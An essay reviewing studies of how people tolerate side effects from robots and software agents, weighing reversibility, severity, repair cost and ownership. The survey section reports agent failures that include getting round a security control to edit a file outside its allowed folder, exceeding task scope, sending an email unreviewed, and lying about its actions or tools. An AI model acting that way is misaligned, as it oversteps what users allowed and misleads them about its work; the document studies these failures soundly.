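The borrowed mug is the best test, since the replacement in the second row may not make up for sentimental value. People might still object to the borrowing because the robot could have dropped the mug. A researcher can control for this by keeping the neighbour, the mug and the risk the same, and changing only whether the robot asked. Both versions would also have to state that the neighbour didn't need the mug that day, or respondents might take her consent as a sign that she could spare it. If people object less when the robot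 asks, neither the risk nor the inconvenience can explain the difference.

An outcome theorist could still argue that unauthorized borrowing makes property less secure in general. To test this, the researcher could add to the scenario that the robot will be scrapped that night and that nobody else will ever know. If people still object just as strongly, that explanation looks weaker, though they may be applying a useful rule out of habit.

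The accounts can also differ over the user's own things. A user who asks a robot to move a box hasn't obviously given it permission to reorganize the cupboard on the way. If permission counts, she may resent the reorganization even if she would have chosen it herself.

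## Does tolerance depend on whether the effect can be undone, and at what cost?

If a side effect is bad because it closes off options, people should tolerate a dirty rug more readily than a broken mug, especially if the rug is quick to clean. The closest thing to a test of this with a working agent is a study by Pochampally and colleagues, in which 20 computer science students used OpenClaw. They concluded that the students trusted the agent less with the email because sending it was irreversible and visible to an outsider, not simply because the stakes were high. The evidence that high stakes alone don't explain the lower trust is stronger than the evidence that irreversibility does.

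### Five tasks and one email

Every student did the same tasks in the same order. OpenClaw had to find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, draft and send an email asking a professor for clarification, recommend one of three internships, plan two busy days, and check which version of an assignment was ready to hand in. The researchers labelled each task's stakes and reversibility in advance. The table shows their labels and the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

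| Task | Stakes | Label | Success | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Send an email | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

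The students' trust in the agent ($p = .003$) and their wish to approve ($p < .001$) differed significantly across the tasks in a Friedman test, which checks whether the same people rate several things differently. Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 (no agreement in how people rank the tasks) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.20 for trust and 0.44 for approval, so the students agreed more about which tasks they wanted to approve than about which tasks they trusted the agent with. In pairwise comparisons, they wanted to approve the email more than any other task. They trusted the agent less with the email than with the deadline, the internship or the submission, but the paper reports no significant difference in trust between the email and the schedule.

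High stakes alone didn't produce this pattern. The submission check had the highest stakes and scored much like the deadline search. The internship advice earned the most trust, although its stakes were moderate, like the email's. However, the researchers labeled the stakes themselves, and the files were invented, so nobody could lose a grade over the wrong version.

The evidence that irreversibility lowered trust is weaker, because the researchers labelled the submission check irreversible too. If that label is right, an irreversible task can leave trust almost unchanged. If we call the check reversible, since OpenClaw only gave advice, the email becomes the only irreversible task, but it is also the only one that reached another person. The students also rated the email's success 0.60 points below that of the next lowest task, so a worse result may explain some of the lower trust.

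Students may also have wanted to approve the email partly because they thought it could be better, which is a good reason to read it before it is sent. The order of the tasks, which was fixed, could be another explanation. The email was the first task in which the agent acted outside the student's machine, so later tasks may have seemed tame by comparison, or the students may have grown used to the agent.

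### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction that an agent acted without authorization, even when its output was good. They distinguish it from automation surprise, an older term for the confusion pilots feel when cockpit systems do something correct but unexpected. A user with delegation regret understands what the agent did and accepts that the work was competent, but wishes the agent had asked first.

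The researchers designed the study to find out whether dissatisfaction came from poor output or from the agent exceeding its authority. They developed the idea of delegation regret while sorting the students' written comments into themes. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student thought the agent had done a good job but called it risky to let it send an email nobody had double-checked. Another admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review the email first.

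These comments leave little doubt that the students wanted to see the email before it was sent, but it is less clear how much they regretted that it was sent. The questionnaire asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, and an unseen email to a professor is an obvious answer even for someone who didn't mind much. Before the session, 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. No rating measured regret directly. The paper treats the score of 4.65 for wanting to approve as evidence of regret, but a user can want to be asked without regretting anything.

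The task was to draft and send the email, so the students had authorized sending in general, and "without authorization" applies only to the particular message. The student who had told OpenClaw to send it explained that they might have wanted to add or leave out some context, which is a concern about the content as well as about who decides.

The schedule task produced a true side effect. OpenClaw gave the students their schedule in its reply but also saved a copy in their folder. Eight of the 20 said this surprised them, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. Anyone could have deleted it in a second, and the ratings for trust and approval stayed close to those for the deadline and the internship. These ratings fit the idea that people tolerate effects they can undo, but they fit a theory based on severity equally well, because the file did no harm. The case also looks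 more like automation surprise than delegation regret.

Some students also disliked the agent reading financial documents unrelated to the tuition deadline. Reading a file leaves nothing to restore, so the complaint is easier to explain if people care about permission than if they care about losing options.

At the end, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. A preview lets the user stop an action before it happens, so someone who wants one might not accept an undo button instead. A researcher could separate the effect of permanence from the effect of lacking permission by having OpenClaw send the same email to the same professor without asking, then show it to the student a minute later. Half the students would learn that they could still recall the email before the professor saw it, and the other half that they couldn't. If the first group minded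 less, neither the quality of the email nor the lack of permission could explain the difference.

### Doing something permanent at a robot's request

The other experiment that bears on permanence is the robot-house study by Salem and colleagues, in which people's willingness to carry out four strange requests depended partly on whether the effects could be undone. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* (Kannan, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a student replication, summarizes the original as finding less cooperation when a task was irrevocable or possibly harmful. This summary leaves unclear how much of the reluctance came from permanence and how much from harm. Many people still went along with requests that would do damage. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured orange juice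 on a plant.

People can take letters back out of a bin, but they can't get juice out of soil or forget a password they have read. The requests also differed in the kind of harm they involved. The absent friend bore the loss each time, but damage to a plant is a different kind of harm from a breach of privacy. Order may have mattered too, because the robot made the four requests one after another, starting with the letters. Washburn and colleagues point out that people who have agreed to something small, such as taking part in a study, become more likely to agree to something larger. So compliance with the later requests may depend partly on compliance with the earlier ones.

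The participants' explanations also make compliance a doubtful measure of what they found acceptable, because people can follow a request without thinking and object to the result later. Salem and colleagues sorted the explanations into overlapping categories and found that 26 of the 40 people said they had just followed instructions. Six expressed regret, including one who said that with hindsight the letters probably shouldn't have gone in the bin.

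Kannan and colleagues had a robot called Fetch tell people where to put household objects. When it pointed to the trash for a full bottle of dish soap, participants hesitated and looked to the researchers for confirmation. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the action as irrevocable. This is weak evidence because the sample was very small and the hesitation was an informal observation. It is still a useful example because anyone could have undone the action by taking the bottle out and wiping it.

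Neither the OpenClaw study nor the robot-house experiment varied permanence while holding harm fixed. This is hard to do, because a stain that never comes out is usually worse than one that lasts a day. A study could get around this by describing a robot that stains a rug the user plans to throw away on Friday and won't have time to clean before then. The stain would wash out in one version and not in the other, but the user would live with it for the same number of days in both. If respondents still object more to the permanent stain, they dislike permanence itself. Otherwise, permanence probably matters to them because it makes the harm last longer.

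### What can be undone and what people believe can be undone

Some of the confusion over the submission check comes from calling a whole task irreversible when its actions can have different effects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) instead sorts single actions by software agents into five classes, with a suggested rule for when the agent may act. The examples in the table are illustrative.

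| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Act | Reading files to find the final version |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Saving a new file in a private folder |
| R2, compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use an approved budget | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
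| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Locking someone out of an account |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation is possible | Never act alone | Emailing a professor |

The submission check and the email fall at opposite ends of this scale, which fits the students' approval ratings. The schedule file would probably be R1, and the complaint that OpenClaw failed to mention it fits the rule that an agent should act and then notify. The students never used this scale, so the match is at most suggestive.

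An action counts as R1, or fully reversible, only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and outside visibility separately, but under this definition an action that an outsider has seen is never fully reversible. The experiment would need a looser standard, under which an agent could undo a calendar invitation by withdrawing it after the professor had glanced at it.

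People can react only to what they believe about an effect. A user who thinks her deleted notes are in the recycle bin may stay calm until she finds it empty. Another may be furious for an hour and then discover a backup. A survey taken straight after the deletions would find more tolerance for the permanent loss than for the reversible one. The OpenClaw study can't detect this kind of mistake, because the researchers chose the reversibility labels and none of their rating scales measured whether the students thought they could undo an action.

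Such mistakes are easy to make. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back by reopening it:

| What was in the tab | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | All returned | All returned | Empty |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Text box that saved every change | All returned | All returned | All returned |

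A user who has often recovered text in Firefox might see no harm in an agent closing a tab, even though the text on the next page might not be recoverable. The browsers also differed in version, settings and how the researchers controlled them, so the results don't show that Safari itself caused the difference.

Undoing an action can also destroy somebody else's work. In another test, an agent edited a text file, and a second person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the second person's work in all four versions of the file. A method that compared the saved copy with both sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second person had changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

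Something similar happened in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The usual command for removing the latest version worked when nobody else had touched the project. But when a contributor had added a version after the agent's, it removed the contributor's version from the history and kept the agent's. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check against that state would have counted the repair as a success. Discounted reachability, which penalizes an effect according to the number of steps needed to undo it, could also assign a low penalty in such a case.

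Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases because they expected some of the recovery methods to be questionable, so the tests show that a familiar undo command can fail, but not how often it does. How to classify a tool is also debatable. The researchers drafted their classifications mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. Ordinary users, without written definitions to follow, probably disagree at least as much.

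A designer can sometimes make an action reversible by saving the earlier state first. Waghmare and Sufi class a database update as R4 by default, but they could reverse one if they had recorded the old values and nobody had changed the same row since. Saving a copy doesn't make an email reversible, because the recipient will still remember what it said.

The alternative is to ask first, which takes up the user's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of their rules to records of 1,209 runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Students who want to approve "important actions" might lose patience with this many requests, but the replay involved no users and so couldn't measure that.

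A study could directly test whether tolerance depends on believing the effect can be undone. Everyone would read that an agent deleted a folder of their photos, but one group would learn that a backup exists before rating the agent, and the other only afterward. If the second group's ratings were much harsher, the difference would come from belief, since the photos were equally safe in both versions. The second group could then rate the agent again, to show whether their resentment goes away once they know the photos can be recovered.

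### What people want from a repair

An agent may still have to clean up after something it can't undo. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of a private one. The agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, posts the spreadsheet in the right place and explains the error. Anyone who read the message still knows what it said, so the leak remains R4 on the scale in *Can You Undo It?*, but most employees would surely prefer the clean-up to nothing.

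To find out what people value in a repair, the researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which a computer agent had caused harm, along with plans for dealing with each one. They first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and explain their choices. They drew eight attributes from these explanations. Then 230 people rated both plans in a pair on each attribute, from 1 to 5, and chose the plan they would want if the harm had happened to them. This produced 1,130 paired judgments.

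A logistic regression estimated how each attribute affected the choice when the other seven stayed the same. The last column gives the coefficients as changes in the odds of choosing a plan.

| Attribute | Coefficient | Change in odds per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.258 | +29% |
| Focus on the core problem | +0.249 | +28% |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | −27% |
| Avoiding side harms | +0.089 | Not significant |
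| Communication | +0.086 | Not significant |
| Respect for the user's autonomy | +0.054 | Not significant |
| Likelihood of success | −0.023 | Not significant |
| Preventing a recurrence | −0.082 | Not significant |

Li and colleagues conclude that people favour quick, targeted repairs even when these are less thorough. For the dirty rug, that would mean scrubbing the stain now rather than sending every carpet in the house to a cleaner. Some of the raters' comments fit this reading. One rater preferred a plan because it would freeze a website immediately, although the other plan was more thorough.

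The importance of some attributes also varied with the subject of the scenario. Speed mattered more in scenarios about routing city traffic, and autonomy and communication mattered more in those about mental health support. These differences are plausible, but the researchers identified the subjects with a statistical model of the text and didn't write matched scenarios that differed only in urgency.

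The results for the other attributes are a reason for caution, because people presumably care whether a repair is likely to work. The attributes probably overlap. A fast, focused plan may also seem more likely to succeed, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these attributes in the regression. Raters may also have given high marks for speed to plans they already liked for other reasons. The researchers recorded these ratings but did not vary the attributes themselves, so we can't tell whether making a plan faster would make more people choose it.

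The result for side harms is especially relevant here because a repair can cause side effects of its own, but it is hard to interpret. Raters were asked whether a plan caused any side harms, but the attribute was then defined as how well the plan avoided them. A rater who saw serious side harms could have given a 5 based on the question or a 1 based on the definition. If raters differed in which one they followed, a real preference could disappear from the average.

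Raters also disagreed about which repair was better. For 130 of the pairs, the researchers had two people give independent ratings, and Cohen's $\kappa$ was only 0.15. This statistic is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For a choice between two equally popular plans,

$$\text{agreement} = 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.575$$

so two raters would pick the same plan between 57% and 58% of the time. Li and colleagues treat this as a finding about people's values. One person wants the damage to stop at once, while another wants a plan for paying the victims back. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same figure could arise if the two plans were about equally good or if the raters found the invented scenarios hard to judge. Asking the same people again a week later would help. Someone with firm values should choose the same plan twice,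 even if nobody else agrees with them.

The ratings were useful for guiding an agent. The researchers trained a small model on them and had it choose among ten recovery plans for each of 50 computer tasks. They estimated that people would prefer the resulting repairs to those of an agent without the model 67% of the time. This doesn't independently confirm the preference for speed, however, because the people judging these repairs were instructed to choose the faster agent if both achieved the same outcome.

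### Repair cost and severity

Both plans in each pair respond to the same harm, so a rater who prefers the faster one can't be reacting to a difference in the original damage. But none of the eight attributes covers money or the hours the user has to spend on a repair. More importantly, the raters chose between repairs and didn't say whether they would tolerate the harm, so someone who preferred the quicker repair could still refuse to use the agent again.

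An apology may also affect tolerance, though it takes little effort and doesn't repair the damage. *Who is responsible?*, a philosophical paper by Stedtler and Leventi (2025), mentions an experiment in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake to robots that blamed the person or the team. In another, male participants preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to apologetic ones with male voices. The response to an apology may therefore depend on who seems to be making it. These experiments compared ways of talking about an error, so they don't show how people value an apology compared with a replacement mug, or whether receiving both makes them more tolerant.

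Stedtler and Leventi also draw attention to who does the repairing, citing research on delivery robots in public places, where construction workers, service workers and passers-by have to make adjustments so that the robots can get through. A company that counted only its own expenses would miss this labour. In the household, a stain that takes an hour to scrub takes up an hour of the user's time if she does it herself and none if the manufacturer sends someone. She might reasonably tolerate it only in the second case.

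None of these experiments varies the cost of repair independently of severity. A researcher could do so by describing a broken mug, keeping its sentimental value and the identical replacement constant, and changing only what the user has to do to get the replacement. In one version, the manufacturer delivers it within an hour. In another, it arrives just as quickly, but the user has to spend that hour filling in forms. Respondents would rate how severe the breakage was and then say whether they would keep the robot. If the forms made them less willing to keep it but didn't change their severity ratings, repair cost would have an effect of its own. If the severity ratings also rose, people would seem to count the cost of repair as part of the damage.

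## Does tolerance fall as severity rises?

A leaked letter is worse than a wet wall, so we would expect people to tolerate it less. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) tested a milder version of this prediction by asking people directly what they would tolerate, which neither the OpenClaw study nor the robot-house experiment did.

### A wet wall, a bumpy ride and a hard stop

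One survey described a household robot that sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. The other described a self-driving car that jolts its passengers by driving fast through potholes and braking hard at stop signs. The researchers screened 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and invited 300 who were over 30, because earlier research suggested that this group was less likely to rush through a survey for the money. After discarding incomplete responses and any finished in under a minute, they had 180 left for each survey.

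| Question | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% (water on the wall) | 87.77% (bumpy ride), 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust is unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if nobody reduces the side effects over time | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would help to prevent the side effect | 74.45% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
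| Would buy what is needed, among those willing to help | 64.39% (at $10) | 62.04% (at $50) |

The tolerance percentages in these surveys match whole numbers of people out of 180 (138, 158 and 103), but not out of 183, a total that readers may come across elsewhere.

The two driving questions come closest to a test of severity, because the same people answered both. Tolerance was lower for the braking than for the bumps. At least 55 of the 180 people would accept the bumps but not the braking, though more than half would accept the braking too.

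The researchers themselves classed hard braking as the more severe effect, and it differs from a bumpy ride in other ways. A passenger can blame the city for a pothole but only the car for hard braking. Stop signs are also more common than potholes on most roads. And although the survey was meant to cover side effects that don't threaten safety, a passenger might well worry about being hit from behind. Any of these differences could explain part of the 30-point drop.

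The average scores don't show whether tolerance falls as severity rises, because respondents gave one score for each domain and the car's score covers both effects. The scores also don't match the yes-or-no answers very well. Although 138 people said they would tolerate water on the wall, only 119 gave a tolerance score of 3 or more, so at least 19 people who said yes chose a 1 or a 2. They may have meant that they would put up with the water but wouldn't like it.

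The answers about prevention support that reading. Since 87.77% would tolerate the bumps and 92.5% would install a sensor to avoid them, at least 80% must have said both, so passengers can tolerate potholes and still care about them. Fewer people would pay for prevention, with only about 48% of all respondents to the household survey willing both to use the protective sheet and to buy it for $10. Each survey offered one product at one price, and nobody actually had to pay, so the answers don't show how much people value a dry wall.

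The surveys also didn't vary reversibility, the cost of repair or the owner. The water would dry and the jolts would stop, neither survey mentioned a repair bill, and the respondent was always the person affected. Someone who forgives a robot for wetting her wall might not forgive it for wetting a neighbour's wall or ruining the wallpaper.

### When a robot makes worse mistakes

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2017) deliberately varied severity in *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust*. Participants used an interactive online storyboard to imagine living with Jace, a fictional humanoid robot that carried out ten household tasks. For one group, Jace did every task correctly. For the other four groups, it got the first three and the last three wrong, and each set of three mistakes was either trivial or severe. In the story, a fire then broke out in the kitchen,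 and participants chose how to deal with it.

The faulty versions of Jace all made six mistakes but differed in how severe those mistakes were. For the 154 people who passed the attention checks, the table shows how far the count for each choice was above or below the number expected if Jace's record had made no difference. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

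| Jace's mistakes | Leave the fire to Jace | Fight it together | Fight it without Jace | Both leave and call the fire brigade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +1.4 | −3.5 | −1.1 |
| Severe, then severe | +0.4 | −2.4 | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Severe, then trivial | −1.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Trivial, then severe | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Trivial, then trivial | −1.3 | +1.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

People who had seen six severe mistakes were more likely to fight the fire without Jace and less likely to work with it. After six trivial mistakes, exactly as many people refused Jace's help as chance would predict. The choices differed significantly across the five groups ($p = .001$), but that test includes the group with the flawless robot, so it alone doesn't show that severe mistakes did more damage than trivial ones. Rossi and colleagues also suggest that severe mistakes reduce trust more when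 they come early, but the evidence is thin because the two groups that saw a mixture had similar results and none of their values reached 2.

*A matter of consequences*, a later and fuller account by Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, lists the mistakes. In the severe ones, Jace charged a phone in a toaster, told a visitor the user's secret, left a pet hamster outside in very cold weather, or brought a dishwashing tablet when the user needed paracetamol. In the trivial ones, it picked the wrong piece of a puzzle, changed the television channel, left a drink out of reach, or put leftover food in the washing machine. Participants didn't entirely agree with this division. They rated the food in the washing machine 4.49 on a scale from 1 (small error) to 7 (big error), above the midpoint.

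The severe mistakes were also harder to undo, since a user can change the channel back but can't make the visitor forget her secret. Some of the mistakes, such as the dishwashing tablet, were failures at the task itself rather than side effects. And the fire measured what people expected of Jace, not what they would forgive. Someone who has watched a robot put a phone in a toaster has good reason to keep it away from a kitchen fire, even if she is still fond of it.

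Rossi and colleagues expect that if a robot breaks a vase while cleaning it, the effect on trust will depend on the vase's value, including its sentimental value. They didn't test this, but it would be a cleaner comparison because the mistake and its permanence stay the same and only the owner's loss changes. Their second study used a real robot and six participants over three weeks, but all of the robot's mistakes were severe and only their timing varied.

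*Take One For the Team* (van Waveren, Carter and Leite, 2019) found no clear link between the severity of a robot's failure and how people judged the robot. Each participant tried to get out of an escape room with the help of Pepper, a humanoid robot that a person controlled remotely. At the end of the game, Pepper either followed the participant's instructions, failed in a way that still left time to escape, or failed in a way that lost the game. People rated its warmth and competence, and how uncomfortable it made them, about the same in all three versions. The only significant difference was that people who had seen the minor failure had less faith in how robust Pepper would be in future escape rooms.

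The failure that lost the game did not do the most damage, as it should have if severity alone drove these judgments. One possible reason is that participants who lost seemed more inclined to blame themselves or the team, a trend in people's comments that van Waveren and colleagues say deserves further study. The stakes were also low, since losing a game does little more than hurt a player's pride.

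### Why a worse outcome can attract more blame

Suppose two robots bump into two tables at the same speed. One knocks over a cheap mug, and the other knocks over an urn holding a grandmother's ashes. Neither robot intended damage, and both were equally careless, but most people would probably blame the second more. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, because the difference was outside the robots' control.

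In Malle and colleagues' model, blame for an accident depends on whether the agent should have prevented it and whether it could have. The severity of the outcome can affect both judgments without changing the judgment about intent. People expect more care near an urn than near a mug, so they may think the robot should have slowed down or taken another route. This criticism is fair if the robot had some way to recognize an urn. If it didn't, people may be blaming it for not knowing something they learned only afterwards.

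Hindsight can affect the other answer. After the urn breaks, the accident may seem easy to foresee, even though the robot had exactly the same information as the one that broke the mug. To separate hindsight from a reasonable demand for care, researchers would need to tell respondents, before revealing the outcome, how likely the robot was to hit the table and what it knew about the things on top.

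The comments from the escape room suggest that people can also blame the robot less as the damage grows. Participants had given Pepper its instructions, so they had some reason to feel responsible when the game was lost. A user who told her robot to hurry might likewise blame herself for the urn. In that case, a low blame rating for the robot wouldn't mean she tolerated the damage, and she might never let it into the room again.

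### What experienced users of software agents call serious

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations of how it should do the task. These failures include side effects, but also flattery, stopping too early and lying about what the agent has done. The researchers listed 23 types from Reddit posts, then recruited 73 frequent users of agents, who could draw on experience rather than having to imagine a robot. Each person read short scenarios, based on real posts, for five of the types and rated how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again. This produced 365 ratings, with 14 to 17 people judging each type.

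Five types differed significantly from the rest in severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Type of failure | What the agent does | Estimated severity |
|---|---|---|
| Security circumvention | Gets round a safety or security control in order to proceed | 4.24 |
| Exposure of information | Reveals data to people or tools that shouldn't have it | 4.14 |
| Premature termination | Stops before the task is finished | 2.35 |
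| Over-escalation | Asks for confirmation when it should just act | 1.93 |
| Tooling misrepresentation | Gives a false account of which tools it has | 1.83 |

These ratings have little to do with how much the agent changes. In one scenario about security circumvention, a coding agent that is allowed to edit files only in a particular folder runs a single command that gives it permission to edit a settings file elsewhere. This would be close to the smallest possible side effect if impact were measured by counting altered files, and a leak may alter no files at all. By contrast, one participant who described an agent expanding a task far beyond what was needed called the failure "not at all serious".

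Severity and tolerance are closely related but not identical in these results. The closest measure of tolerance is the question about delegating again, which averaged 2.14 out of 5 for security circumvention, significantly lower than for the other types. People rated exposure of information almost as severe, but Mittal and colleagues don't single it out as a deterrent. With only 14 raters, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Someone might also reasonably keep using an agent that leaked a file once, as long as she never gave it anything confidential again.

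People generally expected to have more trouble noticing the types of failure they considered more severe. Across the 23 types, the correlation between severity and noticeability was $-0.61$, where $-1$ would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed and 0 that they were unrelated. Mittal and colleagues conclude that noticeability affects how severe a failure seems. This is plausible, because unnoticed damage can keep getting worse. A user who sees the dirty rug at once can clean it before the stain sets.

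But the researchers didn't vary noticeability, and the correlation is between averages for types of failure that differ in many other ways. Security breaches may be both severe and hard to notice without either quality causing the other. Unnecessary questions are annoying at worst, and everyone notices them. In the driving survey, fewer people would tolerate the hard braking than the potholes, even though a passenger would notice both equally well, so something besides noticeability must explain that gap.

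### Failures people have lived through

People rated a failure as less severe if it had happened to them. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who hadn't but thought it plausible, and 64 from people who thought it implausible. Compared with people who had experienced the failure, those who only thought it plausible rated it 0.60 points more severe, and those who thought it implausible rated it 0.84 points more severe. These two groups were also less willing to delegate again, by 0.87 and 0.98 points respectively.

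Mittal and colleagues compare this to the finding in risk research that people give a danger more weight when they have read about it than when they have experienced it. They add that experienced users tend to know a practical fix. However, the study recruited only people who still used agents heavily, so it excluded anyone who had stopped after a disastrous failure. The failures participants remembered may also have been milder than those in the scenarios.

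Few raters had direct experience of the two types at the top of the table. Only 1 of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, and 5 of the 17 who rated security circumvention had. Their lack of experience probably raised the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to fully explain them, since both types scored more than a full point above the rest, a larger gap than the one associated with experience.

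Familiarity may also affect how we read the 2021 surveys. Few respondents had probably owned a robot that sprayed their walls, and they might become more tolerant after living with one for a month. But if familiarity helps mainly because people learn how to prevent the problem, it will help a passenger, who can't do much about how a car brakes, less than a programmer, who can rewrite an agent's instructions after a bad run.

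### Two users who threw the work away

A severity rating doesn't necessarily reflect the effort needed to fix the failure. Mittal and colleagues quote two participants to show this. P034, whose agent had overstepped its authority, listed everything the agent had changed, discarded all of it and redid the intended repair by hand. P034 still called the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. P053, whose agent had expanded the work far beyond what was needed, stopped the agent, left its work unused and started a new discussion about the design, but was extremely likely to delegate again.

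P034 and P053 both took on permanent extra work because of failures they considered minor. P034's project was in Git, so the agent's work was easy to discard, which could explain the low rating. But P034 had to do the job again, and now checks every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary. P053 now limits the time and number of attempts, and requires the agent to get approval before expanding a task.

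The researchers chose these two examples, and neither participant said how long the repair took, so the examples show that effort and severity can diverge but not how often they do. Delegation regret shows that people can also object when there is nothing to repair. An engineer who judged severity by repair time would probably overestimate how serious P034 thought the failure was, while relying only on the severity rating would miss the work P034 had to do.

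### Many small harms

Most agents will cause a large number of small side effects and very few grave ones, so it matters how people add them up. Suppose a robot leaves ten faint marks on a wall, each with a severity of 1, and another leaves a single stain with a severity of 5. There are at least two simple ways to score a set of effects with severities $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$\text{total} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{worst} = \max_i s_i$$

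The ten marks are twice as bad as the stain if the severity of every effect is added up, but a fifth as bad if only the worst effect counts. People could also become less patient with each new mark, so that the tenth bothers them more than the first. Even the total would then be too low.

Engineers usually add up the penalties for side effects. In the simulations that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran alongside their surveys, a car incurs a penalty of 2 for driving fast through a shallow pothole and 5 for a deep one, which may damage the car. When many cars use the same road, the model adds their penalties, so five fast drives through shallow potholes count as much as two through deep ones. The researchers chose these numbers themselves and didn't ask survey participants whether five bumpy rides are as bad as two damaged cars.

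Some evidence suggests that small faults add up. Rossi and colleagues cite work by Muir and Moray, who argued that many small errors do more severe and lasting damage to people's view of a machine than one big error. The storyboard experiment can't confirm this, because every faulty robot made six mistakes and nobody saw one whose only mistake was severe. Six trivial mistakes may still have had some effect. The people who saw them were not unusually likely to reject Jace's help, but they were less ready to leave the fire to it than people who saw a flawless robot.

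The answers about trust in the 2021 surveys also suggest that repetition matters. About a third of respondents to the household survey, and over two fifths of those to the driving survey, said their trust might suffer if nobody reduced the side effects over time. Some may have been thinking of the manufacturer, which would have had plenty of time to fix the problem, rather than of the repetition itself.

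People may tolerate a lot from a machine that corrects its own mistakes. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup, and then correct them. Participants laughed at 35% of its errors, though they laughed about as often when nothing had gone wrong. Seven of the 49 participants came back at least once. The researchers didn't vary severity, and people who got their coffee had lost only a few moments.

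Small failures are also easy to forget. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to describe one occasion on which an agent had let them down, nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had experienced it. People naturally chose a memorable occasion. Most surveys use a similar question, so they will tend to miss minor failures.

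Frequent failures can still be a heavy burden even when each one is slight. One Reddit user in the study complained that an agent strayed from its instructions so often that they had to watch over most of what it did, and the job took several times longer than doing it alone. The survey participants rated one failure at a time, so a user with this complaint could have rated every failure slight and still had good reason to stop delegating.

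## Does it matter whose property is affected?

The surveys about wet walls and bumpy rides asked people about their own homes and comfort. A robot that breaks a neighbour's mug harms someone who never chose to have a robot, and the user may mind this either more or less than losing her own mug. Few experiments with robots or software agents seem to have kept the damage the same and changed only who owns the damaged property. The closest one involved a laundry robot and 39 engineering students.

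### Your shirt or the laboratory's

In *Is it personal?*, Gideoni, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2022) asked each student to bring five items of clothing from home. The students mixed them with clothes from the laboratory and passed them to Sawyer, a robot arm that sorted laundry into bins by colour. The first session included no planned mistakes. In the second, for all but a control group, the experimenter made the arm drop one item on the floor or into a trash can. The item belonged to the student in some cases and to the laboratory in others.

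The students rated their trust in the robot before and after, on a scale from 5 to 25. Trust fell by an average of 4.75 points when the robot dropped the student's own clothing and by 3.6 points when it dropped the laboratory's. It rose by 0.25 in the control group. The difference between the two ownership conditions was in the expected direction but far from significant ($p = .67$).

That gap of 1.15 points is about 0.28 standard deviations, which is a small effect. With roughly 15 students per owner, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect that size. A good chance would require around 200 per owner, so the result doesn't show whether people care who owns the shirt.

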